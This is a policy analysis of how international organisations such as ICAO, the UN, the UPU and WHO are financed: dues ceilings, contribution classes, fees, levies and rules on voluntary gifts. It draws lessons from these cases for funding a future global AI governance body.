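Hackers broke into ICAO's computers in 2016. Early in 2019 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation published an insider's account of the breach, and American officials accused the secretariat of playing it down. Lampert (2019), in *U.S. withholds U.N. aviation dues, calls for immediate whistleblower protections*, reported that Washington wanted ICAO to make more of its documents public and to put into effect a new whistleblower policy, which the Council had approved in June 2019. In October a source told Reuters that the United States had informed the Assembly it would not pay its dues "until further notice".

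The United States withheld less than that suggests. *International Civil Aviation Organization* (2021), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that argues for a hard line on China and Iran, puts the sum at about $2.4 million. An American law required the government to withhold 15 per cent of its contribution to any international organisation that lacked adequate protection for whistleblowers. Because Congress had fixed both the condition and the amount in advance, American diplomats had less to bargain with than if they could have decided for themselves when to threaten a cut and how large to make it.

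ICAO replied that it had already begun "without delay" to formalise the policy, that other countries had praised its progress on transparency, and that it had significantly improved its cyber defences. Its spokesman questioned how the agency could do the safety work the United States had just requested if the United States cut its funding. By September 2020 the State Department had decided to pay the withheld amount. The department said ICAO had carried out important ethics and oversight reforms at American urging, despite resistance from the secretariat and some member states.

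The withholding of US dues cannot explain the Council's decision, because the Council approved the policy before the United States announced that it would withhold them, and other states also supported better oversight. The withholding may well have made a reluctant secretariat act sooner, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the State Department, which had an interest in showing that its pressure had worked. ICAO also dismissed a former senior official who had accused the secretary general of misconduct in December 2019, while the United States was still withholding money over the treatment of whistleblowers.

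Withholding obligatory dues to obtain a reform was undue pressure, even though the Council had already endorsed the reform. Members that approve of the withholding in this case should consider whether they would approve of it if it were used to support a policy they had rejected. FDD recommended that the United States withhold part of its dues again if ICAO went back on the reforms.

### Fuel rules and Secretary Duffy's warning

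ICAO's main climate measure is CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, under which airlines buy carbon credits to compensate for growth in their emissions. An airline that uses approved low-carbon fuel has to buy fewer credits. How ICAO calculates a crop's emissions therefore affects how much producers can charge for fuel made from it.

In February 2025 the environmental committee recommended new treatment for fuel from multi-cropping, the practice of growing two or more crops on the same land. The State Department objected strongly, arguing that the proposal was premature, lacked enough technical justification, and would penalise American farmers while mainly benefiting Brazil. The committee adopted it anyway. Butterworth-Hayes reported the objection in *US government is "considering its financial support to ICAO"* (2025), along with a department spokesperson's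 statement that funding for ICAO was under review.

The timing of the two events does not show that one caused the other. The spokesperson said that the review also covered other international organisations, and the government had started withdrawing from several UN bodies that winter. The department's statement on fuel ended by thanking ICAO and the committee's leaders for their work. The episode is most useful as a case in which the largest contributor stated its position on a commercially important matter and lost, though only at the technical stage. The recommendation still had to go to the Council, where the United States has a vote and could look for allies.

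The link between money and policy became explicit at the Assembly in September 2025. GreenAir News reported that the US Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, told delegates ICAO had strayed from its mandate and wasted resources on social programmes and climate finance. He praised the reforms of the secretary general, Juan Carlos Salazar of Colombia, but wanted the organisation to be leaner and more accountable. He said that progress would affect how President Trump judged future support, and that American payments "come with the basic expectation" that ICAO would fulfil its core responsibilities. In a separate paper, the United States asked the Council to work with other UN bodies to discourage taxes on air travel that some governments had proposed to raise climate finance.

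The Assembly gave him part of what he wanted. It called for further reforms to transparency, accountability and efficiency, and approved a budget that includes an extra CAD 18.9 million in dues for priority work, especially on safety and security. But the Council had proposed that increase before the speech, and described safety and security as the highest concern of all member states. The environmental share of the budget did not shrink. It was 6.0 per cent of regular-budget spending in 2025, and the corresponding goal receives 6.7 per cent in 2026–28, though the comparison is rough because ICAO has changed its categories.

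The Assembly also supported CORSIA unanimously, according to AirlineGeeks' *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly* (2025). The members therefore kept their main climate policy, but the vote is not evidence that they did so against American wishes. Despite his remarks about climate programmes, Duffy did not mention the scheme in his speech, and the United States relied on it in its paper on taxes, arguing that further charges were unnecessary because ICAO already had a robust climate framework.

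### The American position in 2026

At the end of 2025, the United States still owed ICAO half of its dues for the year. This debt of CAD 13.7 million was 81 per cent of all the 2025 dues that members had not yet paid. ICAO's accounts give no reason for it, and the payment may simply have been late. The United States had no debt from previous years by then, and a year earlier, states that were behind only on the current year's dues owed a similar total, CAD 15.0 million. The amount is also small compared with the roughly $5 billion that the country owed the UN in August 2026, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

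ICAO could absorb the delay. Its regular budget held about CAD 60 million in cash and investments, more than four times the unpaid American amount, although part of this was already committed. ICAO's external auditor, the Swiss Federal Audit Office, found no sign that the organisation might be unable to continue operating through 2026. A late payment from the largest contributor therefore threatens ICAO much less than it threatens the UN.

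The United States has meanwhile neglected one of its cheaper means of influence at ICAO, the post of ambassador. The ambassador represents the country on the Council, where persuading other members matters more than the size of a contribution. In September 2026 the White House withdrew its nominee, a former airline pilot, 14 months after nominating him. He had never had a confirmation hearing, and the main pilots' union had called him unqualified (Shepardson, 2026, *White House withdraws former Delta pilot for international aviation post*).

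In November 2026 the United States nevertheless asked ICAO to investigate Mauritius and Seychelles for withdrawing overflight permits, which had disrupted a planned visit by Taiwan's president to Eswatini, according to Arab Times' *US takes China dispute over Taiwan flight restrictions to UN aviation body* (2026). *Überflugsperre für Taiwans Präsidenten* (airliners.de) describes the request as a call for the Council to intervene. The Council may investigate such matters and act as an arbiter. Its response will be a useful test because China and the United States, which together pay 38 per cent of the dues under the draft scale, are on opposite sides.

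### Fang Liu and the exclusion of Taiwan

Fang Liu, a former senior official in China's civil aviation administration, was ICAO's secretary general from 2015 to 2021. The first scale of dues to take effect after her appointment set China's share at 7.95 per cent, well under half of the American share, so her appointment cannot have been a reward for paying the most. She needed the support of other Council members, most of which also paid little.

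The accusations against Liu concern how she used the post. Drawing on an investigation by the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, FDD links the 2016 breach to a hacker group backed by the Chinese state and reports that Liu shelved internal recommendations to investigate further. The hackers reportedly got in through the laptop of an ICAO official whose father was then the Council's president. The senior official whom ICAO later dismissed accused Liu of favouritism and creating a hostile workplace. According to FDD, nobody investigated those complaints, although ICAO had a process for doing so. Duffy called her leadership "disastrous" in his 2025 speech.

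In its replies in Lampert's report, ICAO defended its reforms and cyber defences but not Liu's conduct. The critics quoted here are an American minister and a think tank with a policy agenda on China. Even if all their accusations are true, they do not show that Liu acted on instructions from Beijing, since a head of any nationality might bury an investigation that would embarrass the organisation. The case does show how much a secretary general can decide without asking the members. A secretary general needs neither money nor a vote to shelve a recommendation, and the Council may not learn of it for years.

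Taiwan's exclusion is harder to interpret. Taiwan is not a member of ICAO but attended the 2013 Assembly as a guest. It has not been invited since, although Taipei manages busy airspace. FDD blames Chinese influence during Liu's term. It reports that ICAO ignored Taiwanese concerns about new Chinese flight routes in 2018, left Taiwan's main airport, which ranked eleventh by traffic, off a list of the world's busiest, and shut Taiwan out of discussions on COVID-19. ICAO then blocked critics of the decision on Twitter. The agency defended the blocks as protection against misinformation, and has said that it follows the UN's "One China" policy, which treats Beijing as the only representative of China.

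The timing of Taiwan's exclusion could be explained by Liu taking office in 2015 or by Taiwan electing a government in 2016 that Beijing found less acceptable. China had tolerated the 2013 invitation under the previous Taiwanese government. Taiwan stayed outside the 2022 and 2025 assemblies, after Salazar had replaced Liu, so the exclusion did not depend on having a Chinese national in charge, though one may have applied it more strictly. Most member states recognise Beijing and might well keep Taiwan out even if China paid the minimum dues and held no senior posts.

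Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO is the clearest and longest defeat for the United States there. In 2013 the United States passed a law requiring a strategy to win observer status for Taiwan, and in 2020 members of both parties protested against the exclusion. It has been the largest payer throughout but has not secured that status. China's formal position has also not risen in line with its dues. Its share of the budget has grown by 45 per cent since the 2020–22 scale, but over the same period it lost the post of secretary general to a Colombian.

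### Industry in the environmental committee

InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank that studies how companies affect climate policy, argues in *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) that airlines and manufacturers have captured ICAO's climate work. The charge has little to do with dues. Industry supplied about 31 per cent of delegates at four full meetings of ICAO's environmental committee since the Paris Agreement of 2015. At the February 2025 meeting, industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones by 14 to one. The committee excludes the media, does not publish participants' submissions and makes delegates sign non-disclosure agreements. The UN's climate negotiations and its shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization, have no such agreements.

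InfluenceMap argues that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents 350 airlines, proposed CORSIA, helped develop it and then campaigned successfully to weaken it. It adds that ICAO has adopted the industry's position by urging member states to oppose environmental taxes on flying. Industry delegates also sit in the working groups that prepare the research behind each proposal.

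Money explains little of this. Boeing, Airbus and IATA together gave less than CAD 1 million to ICAO's voluntary funds in 2019–21, about 4 per cent of the total and equivalent to a tiny fraction of the regular budget. Their main contribution is technical knowledge. A committee that sets limits on engine emissions needs people who know what engines can do, and many of them work for manufacturers.

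There is stronger evidence that the industry has access to the organization than that it has captured it. Attendance figures do not show who decided, since governments nominate the committee's members and industry delegates are observers. Governments may also want lenient rules for their own reasons. The United States opposed taxes on flying as firmly as the airlines did, so any influence from its dues would have pushed the organization in the same direction as the industry's lobbying. Distinguishing the two influences would require cases in which the industry wanted one thing and most governments another. The confidentiality rules make such cases hard to find, which is a good reason to change the rules.

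The fuel dispute also complicates the charge, because it arose at the same February 2025 meeting. The State Department complained that the committee's recommendation harmed the American aviation industry as well as farmers. But airlines and farmers have different interests, and an airline that wants cheap approved fuel might welcome a rule that helps Brazilian growers. Part of the industry could therefore benefit from a decision that the United States opposed.

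ICAO has publicly defended the scheme more than the process. At its air transport conference in November 2026, it said that delegates had cited CORSIA as a successful example of international standards, according to Gibertini. *ICAO Assembly/42 Report* (2025), by the industry coalition ATAG, records the Council's view in 2025 that the scheme was on track. Neither statement addresses the complaint about secrecy, but at the February 2025 meeting some members of the committee proposed a group to discuss its governance. ICAO also remains close to the industry. In October 2026, IATA announced in *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply* (2026) that ICAO had joined an alliance to increase the supply of carbon credits that airlines can use. This may help the scheme function, but it also puts the body that sets the rules in a partnership that benefits the airlines that must follow them.

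### Money compared with posts, expertise and access

American money had its clearest effect on how the secretariat ran itself. It probably sped up a reform that the Council had approved, and it may have strengthened calls for efficiency that other members shared. There is no comparable sign that it changed a technical recommendation or a decision about who may attend. The United States has paid more than a fifth of ICAO's dues for decades, but its defeats on fuel and Taiwan are good evidence that it has not captured the organization. However, these are only a handful of cases, and they became public because somebody objected. They would not include proposals that the secretariat never made for fear of losing American support.

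Several features of ICAO probably limit what a large payer can obtain. Dues set by a published formula fund most of the work on standards, and the largest payer has one Council vote out of forty. The case cannot show how much each feature contributes. It also does not show that a similar body would be safe if one state paid half of its budget, because no state paid close to that share of ICAO's budget in the years these scales cover.

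The other channels of influence cost much less than dues. American loans of staff in 2025 cost about 9 per cent of what the country owed in dues, and the companies' gifts cost them even less. A lower ceiling on dues would not have changed the number of industry delegates, the secrecy of the committee's papers or a secretary general's power to shelve an investigation. Those weaknesses call for different rules. FDD recommended a mechanism for investigating any secretary general or Council president, and InfluenceMap's criticisms point towards publishing submissions and ending non-disclosure agreements. The two think tanks have very different politics, but both found that members could not see enough of what was happening inside the organisation.

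## Setting each member's dues

ICAO pays for most of its work on standards with dues, which a published formula divides among the members. A drafter who wants the same protection for a new body first has to decide how much of the budget dues should cover, and then how to divide them. T20 (2023), a network of think tanks that advises the G20 governments, recommends that dues cover at least half of UN bodies' budgets. WHO's members agreed in 2022 that dues should cover 50 per cent of its budget by 2030, according to Baumann and Haug. The proportion matters because a ceiling limits only dues, and a large member such as the invented State A can give any amount on top.

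### How the UN calculates the shares

Most UN agencies copy the UN's scale of assessments and adjust it only for differences in membership. The General Assembly sets the scale every three years on the principle that members should pay broadly according to their capacity. An 18-member committee prepares the figures, and the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) explains the method.

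The calculation starts with gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents. UN statisticians convert each country's GNI to US dollars, average it and divide it by the total for all members. They run the whole calculation twice, once with three-year averages and once with six-year averages, and take the mean of the two results. The current scale, for 2025–27, uses data from 2017 to 2022, so dues lag behind a growing economy but do not jump after one unusual year. The statisticians told the committee that the choice of period affects the result more than any other element, and that no period is technically better than another.

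The UN next adjusts for foreign debt in countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold. It assumes that a country repays its debt over eight years, so it subtracts an eighth of the debt from the country's annual income. For a hypothetical country with 20 million people, a GNI of $100 billion and a foreign debt of $40 billion, the UN would subtract $5 billion and count $95 billion, or $4,750 per person.

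Countries whose income per person is below the average for all members then receive a further reduction. The average was $11,473 in the six-year data. The UN cuts a country's share by 80 per cent of the percentage by which it falls short of the average. The invented country falls short by 58.6 per cent, so its share drops by 46.9 per cent, and it pays roughly as if its income were $50 billion. Members above the average, except the one at the ceiling, make up the difference, which raised their shares by 13.6 per cent in the same data.

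Finally, the UN applies a floor and two ceilings. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent of the budget, none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01 per cent, and no member pays more than 22 per cent. In the latest data, the debt adjustment shifted 0.8 percentage points of the budget from some members to others, the low-income adjustment shifted 7.9 points, and the 22 per cent ceiling shifted 3.3 points. NYU CIC's *The UN Liquidity Crisis* (2024) notes that the United States is the only member that benefits from that ceiling.

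Members introduced the debt adjustment in 1986, during a debt crisis, and it is still in place. Some on the committee complain that most of the relief now goes to upper-middle-income countries, including some that are themselves large lenders. Others call the adjustment essential for measuring capacity to pay. An expiry date would have forced members to decide whether they still wanted it.

The low-income adjustment makes a country's dues jump when it rises above the average, because it loses its own reduction and starts to pay for other countries' reductions. Between the data for the last scale and those for the current one, the number of countries receiving the reduction fell only from 131 to 130, but their combined share of members' income fell from 36 to 17 per cent. Only China is large enough to explain that drop. Its share of dues rose by 4.75 percentage points, which The Japan Times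 (2024) attributed to economic growth, but part of the rise must have come from crossing the average. Until 1979 the UN spread the cost of the adjustment over all members, including those below the average. This made the jump smaller, but countries just below the average could end up paying more than they saved.

The 2025–27 shares below come from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). Each dollar amount is roughly the member's share of the 2026 regular budget of $3.45 billion reported by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

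| Member | Share 2019–21, per cent | Share 2025–27, per cent | Dues for 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 22.0 | 759 |
| China | 12.0 | 20.0 | 690 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 6.9 | 239 |
| Germany | 6.1 | 5.7 | 196 |
| United Kingdom | 4.6 | 4.0 | 138 |
| France | 4.4 | 3.9 | 133 |

Four states now pay more than half of the UN's dues. The Herfindahl index is about 0.10, the same as if ten members paid equal shares, so the UN's dues are slightly more concentrated than ICAO's. A member at the floor paid $31,509 in 2024, while the African Union's smallest annual contribution is $350,000. American critics object to the gap between the largest and smallest payers. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Push for Fundamental Changes* points out that the United States pays 22,000 times as much as the members that pay least. The richer members below the ceiling also have grounds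 to complain, because under the 2022–24 scale most of them paid about 30 per cent more than their share of world income.

### How the ceiling fell

The ceiling on dues began as a concession to the largest payer. Under the 1946 formula, the United States would have owed almost half of the budget. American diplomats argued that no member should pay more than 25 per cent but offered to pay a third because of wartime destruction elsewhere. Members settled on 39.89 per cent and raised everyone else's dues, according to United Nations records of a later budget debate.

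The ceiling fell in small steps to 31.52 per cent by 1971. An official American commission then recommended that the country reduce its share to 25 per cent over several years while maintaining or increasing its total contribution. In its *Telegram From the Department of State* (1971), the U.S. Department of State agreed with the American mission in New York that it was a bad time to campaign for this. Yet the ceiling reached 25 per cent with the 1974 scale. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *A New United Nations Funding Mechanism*, explain that new members, especially Italy, Japan and, in 1973, Germany, had made the reductions much easier because their dues filled much of the gap.

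No such newcomer helped with the most recent reduction in the ceiling. In 1997 the European Union said a ceiling below 25 per cent would be "unreasonable and contrary to the principle of equity", according to a United Nations (1997) record. But the United States had large arrears and agreed to pay most of them if the ceiling fell to 22 per cent, which it did in 2001. Members thus rewarded a debtor with permanently lower dues, which a charter should try to prevent.

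How much a fixed ceiling saves the largest member depends on that member's economy and on which other states join. In 2007–09 the 22 per cent ceiling shifted 8.5 percentage points of the budget to other members, but in 2016–18 it shifted only 0.8. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) applies the UN scale with the same ceiling, but the United States is not a party. Without the United States, China's share would be about a quarter before the ceiling is applied, so the ceiling lowers China's dues. The drafters of a global AI body may not know which large states will join, so they should calculate the dues for each likely combination.

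### Palme's idea of a much lower ceiling

Olof Palme, the prime minister of Sweden, supported a lower ceiling for the opposite reason to the Americans. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Olof Palme of Sweden* (1985), for the UN's fortieth anniversary, he criticised countries that withheld dues selectively for political reasons and raised the idea of reducing the largest share any member had to pay. He said more even dues would show that the UN belonged to all nations and would make it "less dependent on contributions from any single member State". He accepted that other members, including Sweden, would have to pay somewhat more.

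The proposal is usually described as a 10 per cent ceiling. IPS's *Is it Time to End Cheque Book Diplomacy at the UN?* (2018) gives that figure, while Transcend's *Responding to US Budget Cuts for United Nations* gives 10 to 12 per cent. The prepared text of the speech contains no figure, only an offer to take part in discussions. The percentage may come from other Swedish statements or from later supporters.

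James Paul, who once headed the UN monitoring group Global Policy Forum, told IPS that the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, rejected the idea outright to keep the influence that came with paying the most. Many other members preferred to keep their own dues low. A group of 18 experts that the UN had asked to propose reforms discussed the question in 1986 but made no recommendation. According to Raghavan's *United Nations* (1986), one of the group's vice-chairmen told a seminar that this was because very many countries thought it unjust to abandon the capacity-to-pay principle for the benefit of the United States, or to accept that a country could use its own laws to escape an international obligation.

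Palme's idea would now benefit two states, the United States and China. A 10 per cent ceiling on the current scale would cut their combined share by 22 percentage points and raise the other members' dues by about 38 per cent. Japan's share would go from 6.9 to 9.6 per cent and Germany's from 5.7 to 7.9, which would cost Germany about $75 million more a year. It would take seven states instead of four to supply half of the budget. Paul argues that such sums are trivial in national budgets and suggests phasing in the change over ten years. Affordability is probably not the main obstacle, but governments may still refuse to pay more on behalf of the two largest economies.

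### What a ceiling costs

The trade-off is clearer in a smaller body. Suppose one needs $100 million a year, one member has half of the total capacity to pay, and nine others share the rest equally. Without a ceiling, the large member owes $50 million and each of the nine owes $5.6 million. A 22 per cent ceiling cuts the large member's dues to $22 million and raises each smaller member's to $8.7 million. Relative to their capacity, the nine then pay three and a half times as much as the large member.

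In return, the nine get a body that can survive the large member's departure. They could replace its $22 million by each paying 28 per cent more, whereas without the ceiling they would have to double their dues. The large member saves $28 million a year, but it might still object, as Shultz did, if it valued the influence more than the money. The nine have the votes to reject a ceiling, but the large member may refuse to join without one. The nine would then have to fund the whole budget themselves or accept a much smaller body.

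The members could also keep the nine states' dues at $50 million in total and cut the budget. Those dues would have to cover 78 per cent of the new budget, so it would be $64 million, a cut of 36 per cent. George Davidson, a former UN official, made a similar proposal in 1986. According to Raghavan, Davidson combined a lower ceiling with a budget cut of about $100 million, so that no other member would pay more in dollars than before. Reducing the ceiling from 25 to 10 per cent without raising any other member's dues would have required cutting the budget by one-sixth.

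How the large member uses its savings matters as much as the ceiling. If it gave the $28 million back as earmarked contributions, it would supply 39 per cent of a total income of $128 million and directly control more than half of what it gave. The American commission of 1971 proposed a similar shift, with the United States paying a smaller share of dues but contributing no less in total. A low ceiling therefore does little unless the charter also limits voluntary contributions. It also does not guarantee that members will pay their remaining dues. Members owed the UN an all-time high of $6.5 billion in 2026, according to a United Nations meeting record.

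A few bodies use measures other than income. The International Maritime Organization divides 85 per cent of its dues according to the size of members' merchant fleets, 12 per cent according to the UN scale and 3 per cent equally. T20 wants the UN formula itself to take account of how each state relates to major global problems. For an AI body, the equivalent might be a country's computing capacity. States with the greatest stake in the rules would then pay more, but funding would probably also become more concentrated, because a few countries have most of the large data centres. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would instead charge every member the same percentage of its GNI, with no exemptions. That would end the bargaining over relief but also remove the ceiling.

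### The postal union's classes

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail, does not calculate dues from income. Each member belongs to a contribution class worth a fixed number of units, a system that the World AI Cooperation Organization has borrowed. Baumann and Haug count ten classes, from one unit to 50. The union also has a class of a tenth of a unit, as APPU's *Interim Contribution Unit* (2025) mentions. A member's dues are its units divided by the units of all members, multiplied by the budget:

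dues = budget × own units ÷ total units

A member therefore pays at most 50 times as much as one in the one-unit class, compared with 22,000 times under the UN scale.

The largest share depends on what the other members choose. *UPU Membership*, an older list, includes 189 members. If one member were in the 50-unit class and the rest in the one-unit class, that member would pay 21 per cent of the budget. If ten members were in the top class and the other 179 paid one unit each, the largest share would be 7.4 per cent. The classes thus keep the largest share low if the body has many members and several volunteer for the top class. In a small body they may not limit concentration at all. In the example of a body with ten members, the large state would pay 53 per cent if it took 50 units and the others took five each.

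Members choose their class when they join, according to Baumann and Haug. Under an older version of the Universal Postal Union constitution, the Swiss government fixed the class by agreement with the new member. That check is useful because a state that chooses freely has an obvious reason to choose low. Governments have a similar choice under the UN Environment Programme's voluntary scale, which suggests an amount for each of them. In 2022 only 45 states paid the full suggested amount, and China gave $1.35 million instead of $12 million. Under a class system, a state owes the dues once it has chosen its class, but it has the same incentive to choose low.

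Pressure for lower classes continues after members join. The Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU) based its dues on members' UPU classes until 2018, according to APPU's *Development of Financial Contributions System* (2025). It later adopted an interim class of half a unit, and in 2025 a committee considered reducing this to a quarter or a tenth. The committee preferred a quarter, arguing that a tenth would understate the benefits of membership. It also wanted to limit how much more other members would have to pay to cover the difference. A charter that uses classes should specify who can approve a move to a lower one and how much notice a member must give.

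### Fees, levies and endowments

These formulas all leave a body dependent on governments. The main alternative in use is to charge for services. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs international systems for registering patents and trademarks, gets 95 per cent of its income from fees, so no single government can cause a financial crisis there by withholding its dues. But few other bodies provide a service that customers need as much. Fees and similar income came to $3.6 billion across the UN system in 2016, about 7 per cent of total income according to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, and the share has barely risen since.

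A body funded by fees depends on its customers, and its staff may put paid services ahead of work that members want but nobody buys. Baumann and Haug cite recent scandals at the UN Office for Project Services, which earns most of its income by managing projects for others, as a warning against relying too heavily on fees. An AI body that charged developers for testing their models would face a sharper conflict, because a few companies might supply most of its fees and it would have to fail their models when they were unsafe. It could reduce the risk by making the tests compulsory, so that developers could not take their business elsewhere, and by letting members set the price.

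Fees can also affect votes. The Universal Postal Union (UPU) has a separate group for postal payment services, and its *New PPSUG Membership fees* lists the charges. Each member pays between 3,500 and 8,300 Swiss francs a year depending on its class, plus a charge per transaction that falls from 0.08 francs to less than 0.01 francs as volume grows. The class also determines voting rights, and a member may choose a higher class than its UPU dues imply, but not a lower one. The sums are small, but this arrangement is risky for a regulator because any member willing to pay more can get more votes.

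A levy takes a percentage of the activity a body deals with, whether or not the payer uses the body's services. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, developing countries could sell credits for cutting emissions, and a 2 per cent levy on those credits went to a fund for adapting to climate change. The levy raised only $215 million in more than a decade from 2009, and revenue declined in later years. The fund depended on a market it did not control. A levy can also give a body a financial interest in the growth of an activity it may need to restrain.

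Governments have also resisted levies. According to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, the United States demanded a promise that the UN would not discuss "international taxes". The Global Policy Forum's *Alternative Financing for the UN* blames American opposition for blocking debate on them. Suggestions for a levy to finance the newer climate fund for loss and damage have made little progress.

A levy on computing power or AI revenue would meet the same resistance, and its designers would have to define what counts as AI computing or AI revenue and give someone the power to audit it. A body that needed $50 million a year could raise it with a levy of only 0.1 per cent on a $50 billion base. Collecting the levy would be harder. If national tax authorities collected it, the states where the largest AI companies are based could stop passing the money on, and the body would again depend on one or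 two governments. If companies paid directly, the body would depend on the firms it was supposed to judge.

An endowment avoids annual collection because the body invests a large initial sum and spends only part of the returns. At a spending rate of 4 per cent, a budget of $50 million needs an endowment of $1.25 billion, and the UN's regular budget would need about $86 billion. Few donors could provide such sums, so the initial gifts would probably be very concentrated. Donors would have the most influence while negotiating the terms, and less afterwards if they could neither take the money back nor attach later conditions. The body would then depend on financial markets, and its members would lose the control they have when they approve the dues each year. An endowment might therefore suit a limited purpose, such as paying a core staff through a funding crisis, better than the whole budget.

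## Deciding which voluntary money to accept

A ceiling on dues does not stop a rich member from giving more, and few bodies can afford to refuse all gifts. A charter therefore needs rules on which voluntary money the secretariat may accept and on what terms. WHO is a useful case because its members gave up a rule that protected core funding and are now trying to reduce the organisation's dependence on gifts.

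### How gifts came to dominate WHO's income

In the 1970s, dues supplied three-quarters of WHO's revenue. As Iwunna and colleagues recount, the World Health Assembly limited increases in dues to inflation in the early 1980s and allowed none from 1993. By then gifts were overtaking dues as the main source of income. Gifts rose from 75 per cent of WHO's two-year programme budget in 2010–11 to 88 per cent in 2020–21. The pandemic explains part of the increase, because contributions in 2020–21 were about $2.2 billion more than the $5.8 billion budget that members had approved.

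| Voluntary contributions to WHO | 2010–11, $ million | Share | 2020–21, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked for a specific purpose | 2,649 | 91% | 6,224 | 89% |
| Earmarked for a broad theme | 14 | 0.5% | 480 | 7% |
| Unrestricted | 235 | 8% | 285 | 4% |

WHO changed its categories during the decade, so the comparison is approximate. Donors became more willing to fund broad themes, such as universal health coverage, but the unrestricted share of their gifts halved. The amount of unrestricted money also fluctuated, falling to $148 million in 2016–17.

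The United States gave the most over the whole period, followed by the Gates Foundation and the United Kingdom. Germany gave the most in 2020 and 2021, partly because the United States had suspended its support. The Gates Foundation's earmarked gifts of $752 million in 2020–21 were equal to 13 per cent of the approved budget, or 9 per cent of the money WHO eventually received. The foundation has no vote in the Assembly, and no scale of assessments or ceiling applies to it. Drug companies and their foundations gave less than 2 per cent of voluntary contributions, but the $51.8 million they gave in 2016 was more than all the member states of Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Central Asia and Eastern Europe gave together.

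None of the extra money in 2020–21 went to the base programmes, which cover most of WHO's ordinary work. Most went to emergencies and polio. Polio was already the best-funded programme in 2016, with 23.5 per cent of the budget, according to Social Watch's *The 2030 Agenda, donor priorities and UN mandates* (2018), a briefing critical of donor influence. A report by UN inspectors, reproduced in FAO's *Voluntary Contributions in United Nations System Organizations* (2008), found a similar imbalance in WHO's 2002–03 funding. WHO raised as much as it had budgeted for, but emergency work and immunisation received too much, and programmes for safer pregnancy and women's health received too little. The balance improved in the next two years, when WHO was holding regular talks with about 20 donors.

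These gaps are good evidence that donors changed what WHO did, but weaker evidence of undue influence, because members had approved work on polio and emergencies, and a pandemic is a good reason to spend more on emergencies. WHO's other work suffered because WHO had too little core money to compensate. Unrestricted gifts and dues together were only about 16 per cent of the final budget in 2020–21, and much of the dues went on staff.

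### WHO's attempt to reverse the change

In 2022, WHO's members set a target for dues to cover half of the base budget by 2030. To meet it, they must raise dues from $957 million to $2,182 million for each two-year period. An independent panel on the pandemic had recommended that dues cover two-thirds. The base budget excludes polio and emergency appeals, so WHO could meet the target and still depend on voluntary contributions for most of its income. Dues of $2,182 million would have been only 27 per cent of everything it received for its programmes in 2020–21.

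The Assembly approved a first increase of 20 per cent for 2024–25 and, in May 2025, another 20 per cent for 2026–27. The two increases bring dues to about $1.38 billion, or 32 per cent of the base budget used for the target. Dues would have to rise a further 58 per cent to reach half of that budget. The May 2025 Assembly also cut the planned base budget for 2026–27 from a proposed $5.3 billion to about $4.2 billion. WHO will collect less than the agreed dues because the United States, the largest payer, left in January 2026.

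WHO's members sensibly tied the target to the size of the 2022–23 base budget. If they had used each year's actual budget, a collapse in gifts would have brought the target closer without any member paying more. However, inflation erodes the value of a fixed sum. Iwunna and colleagues welcome the reform but doubt that higher dues will be enough, because donors' reasons for earmarking remain the same. They recommend that WHO's members study those reasons.

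WHO's members adopted separate rules for private donors in 2016, in the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors. WHO refuses all dealings with the tobacco and arms industries. It may not take money from a company with a direct commercial interest in the project concerned, with exceptions for clinical trials and product development, and it does not accept staff on loan from companies. A company might try to give through a foundation instead, so WHO treats a foundation as separate only if it makes decisions independently of the company. Commercial interest can be hard to judge. A vaccine maker has an obvious interest in a trial of its own vaccine, but it may also gain from a general immunisation programme, which might buy its vaccines.

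### Rules on gifts and how donors can evade them

The most obvious safeguard is to have members approve gifts. WHO's constitution allows the Assembly or the board to decide whether a gift's conditions are acceptable. But WHO signed 1,300 agreements for voluntary contributions in 2021, about five per working day, and a board that meets a few times a year cannot examine them all. A charter could require a vote only on gifts above 1 per cent of annual income and let the secretariat accept the rest on standard terms. In the invented $100 million body, a donor could avoid the vote by splitting a $3 million gift into four, so the rule should count everything that one donor gives in a year. Approval is a weak check when money is short, because a board that dislikes the conditions may still accept the gift if it needs the money.

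Banning certain conditions avoids some of that pressure. The heads of UN organisations agreed two decades ago to refuse gifts with conditions that affect procurement or recruitment. By then, the World Food Programme had listed 17 kinds of donor condition, and one donor had chosen the programme's local partners and decided how much to pay them. But the UN policy lets the head of each organisation grant exceptions. The head is also responsible for raising money, so a charter should leave exceptions to the board. A ban still cannot prevent a donor from making a demand in conversation and leaving it out of the contract.

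A minimum core share prevents earmarked money from outgrowing the rest. In the invented body, core funding is half of income. If half were the minimum and State A offered another $10 million with an earmark, accepting it would reduce core funding to 45 per cent of income. The body would have to refuse the gift or find $10 million of core money to match it. This is the only rule here that gives a donor that wants to earmark money a reason to give unrestricted money as well.

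WHO once had a similar rule. According to Social Watch, it required dues to cover 51 per cent of the budget, and members lifted it in 1998 because dues had fallen short. Gifts had probably overtaken dues several years earlier, so WHO was probably breaking the rule before members lifted it. A minimum is most likely to fail in a financial crisis, when members need it most. Putting it in the charter, where an amendment needs a large majority, would make it harder to abandon but could also force the body to refuse money it badly needs.

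Donors and secretariats can also meet a minimum by relabelling money. WHO has labelled thematic funds "voluntary contributions—core", although donors restrict them to subjects such as polio. The charter should therefore exclude thematic gifts from core funding and count trust funds and special accounts in total income.

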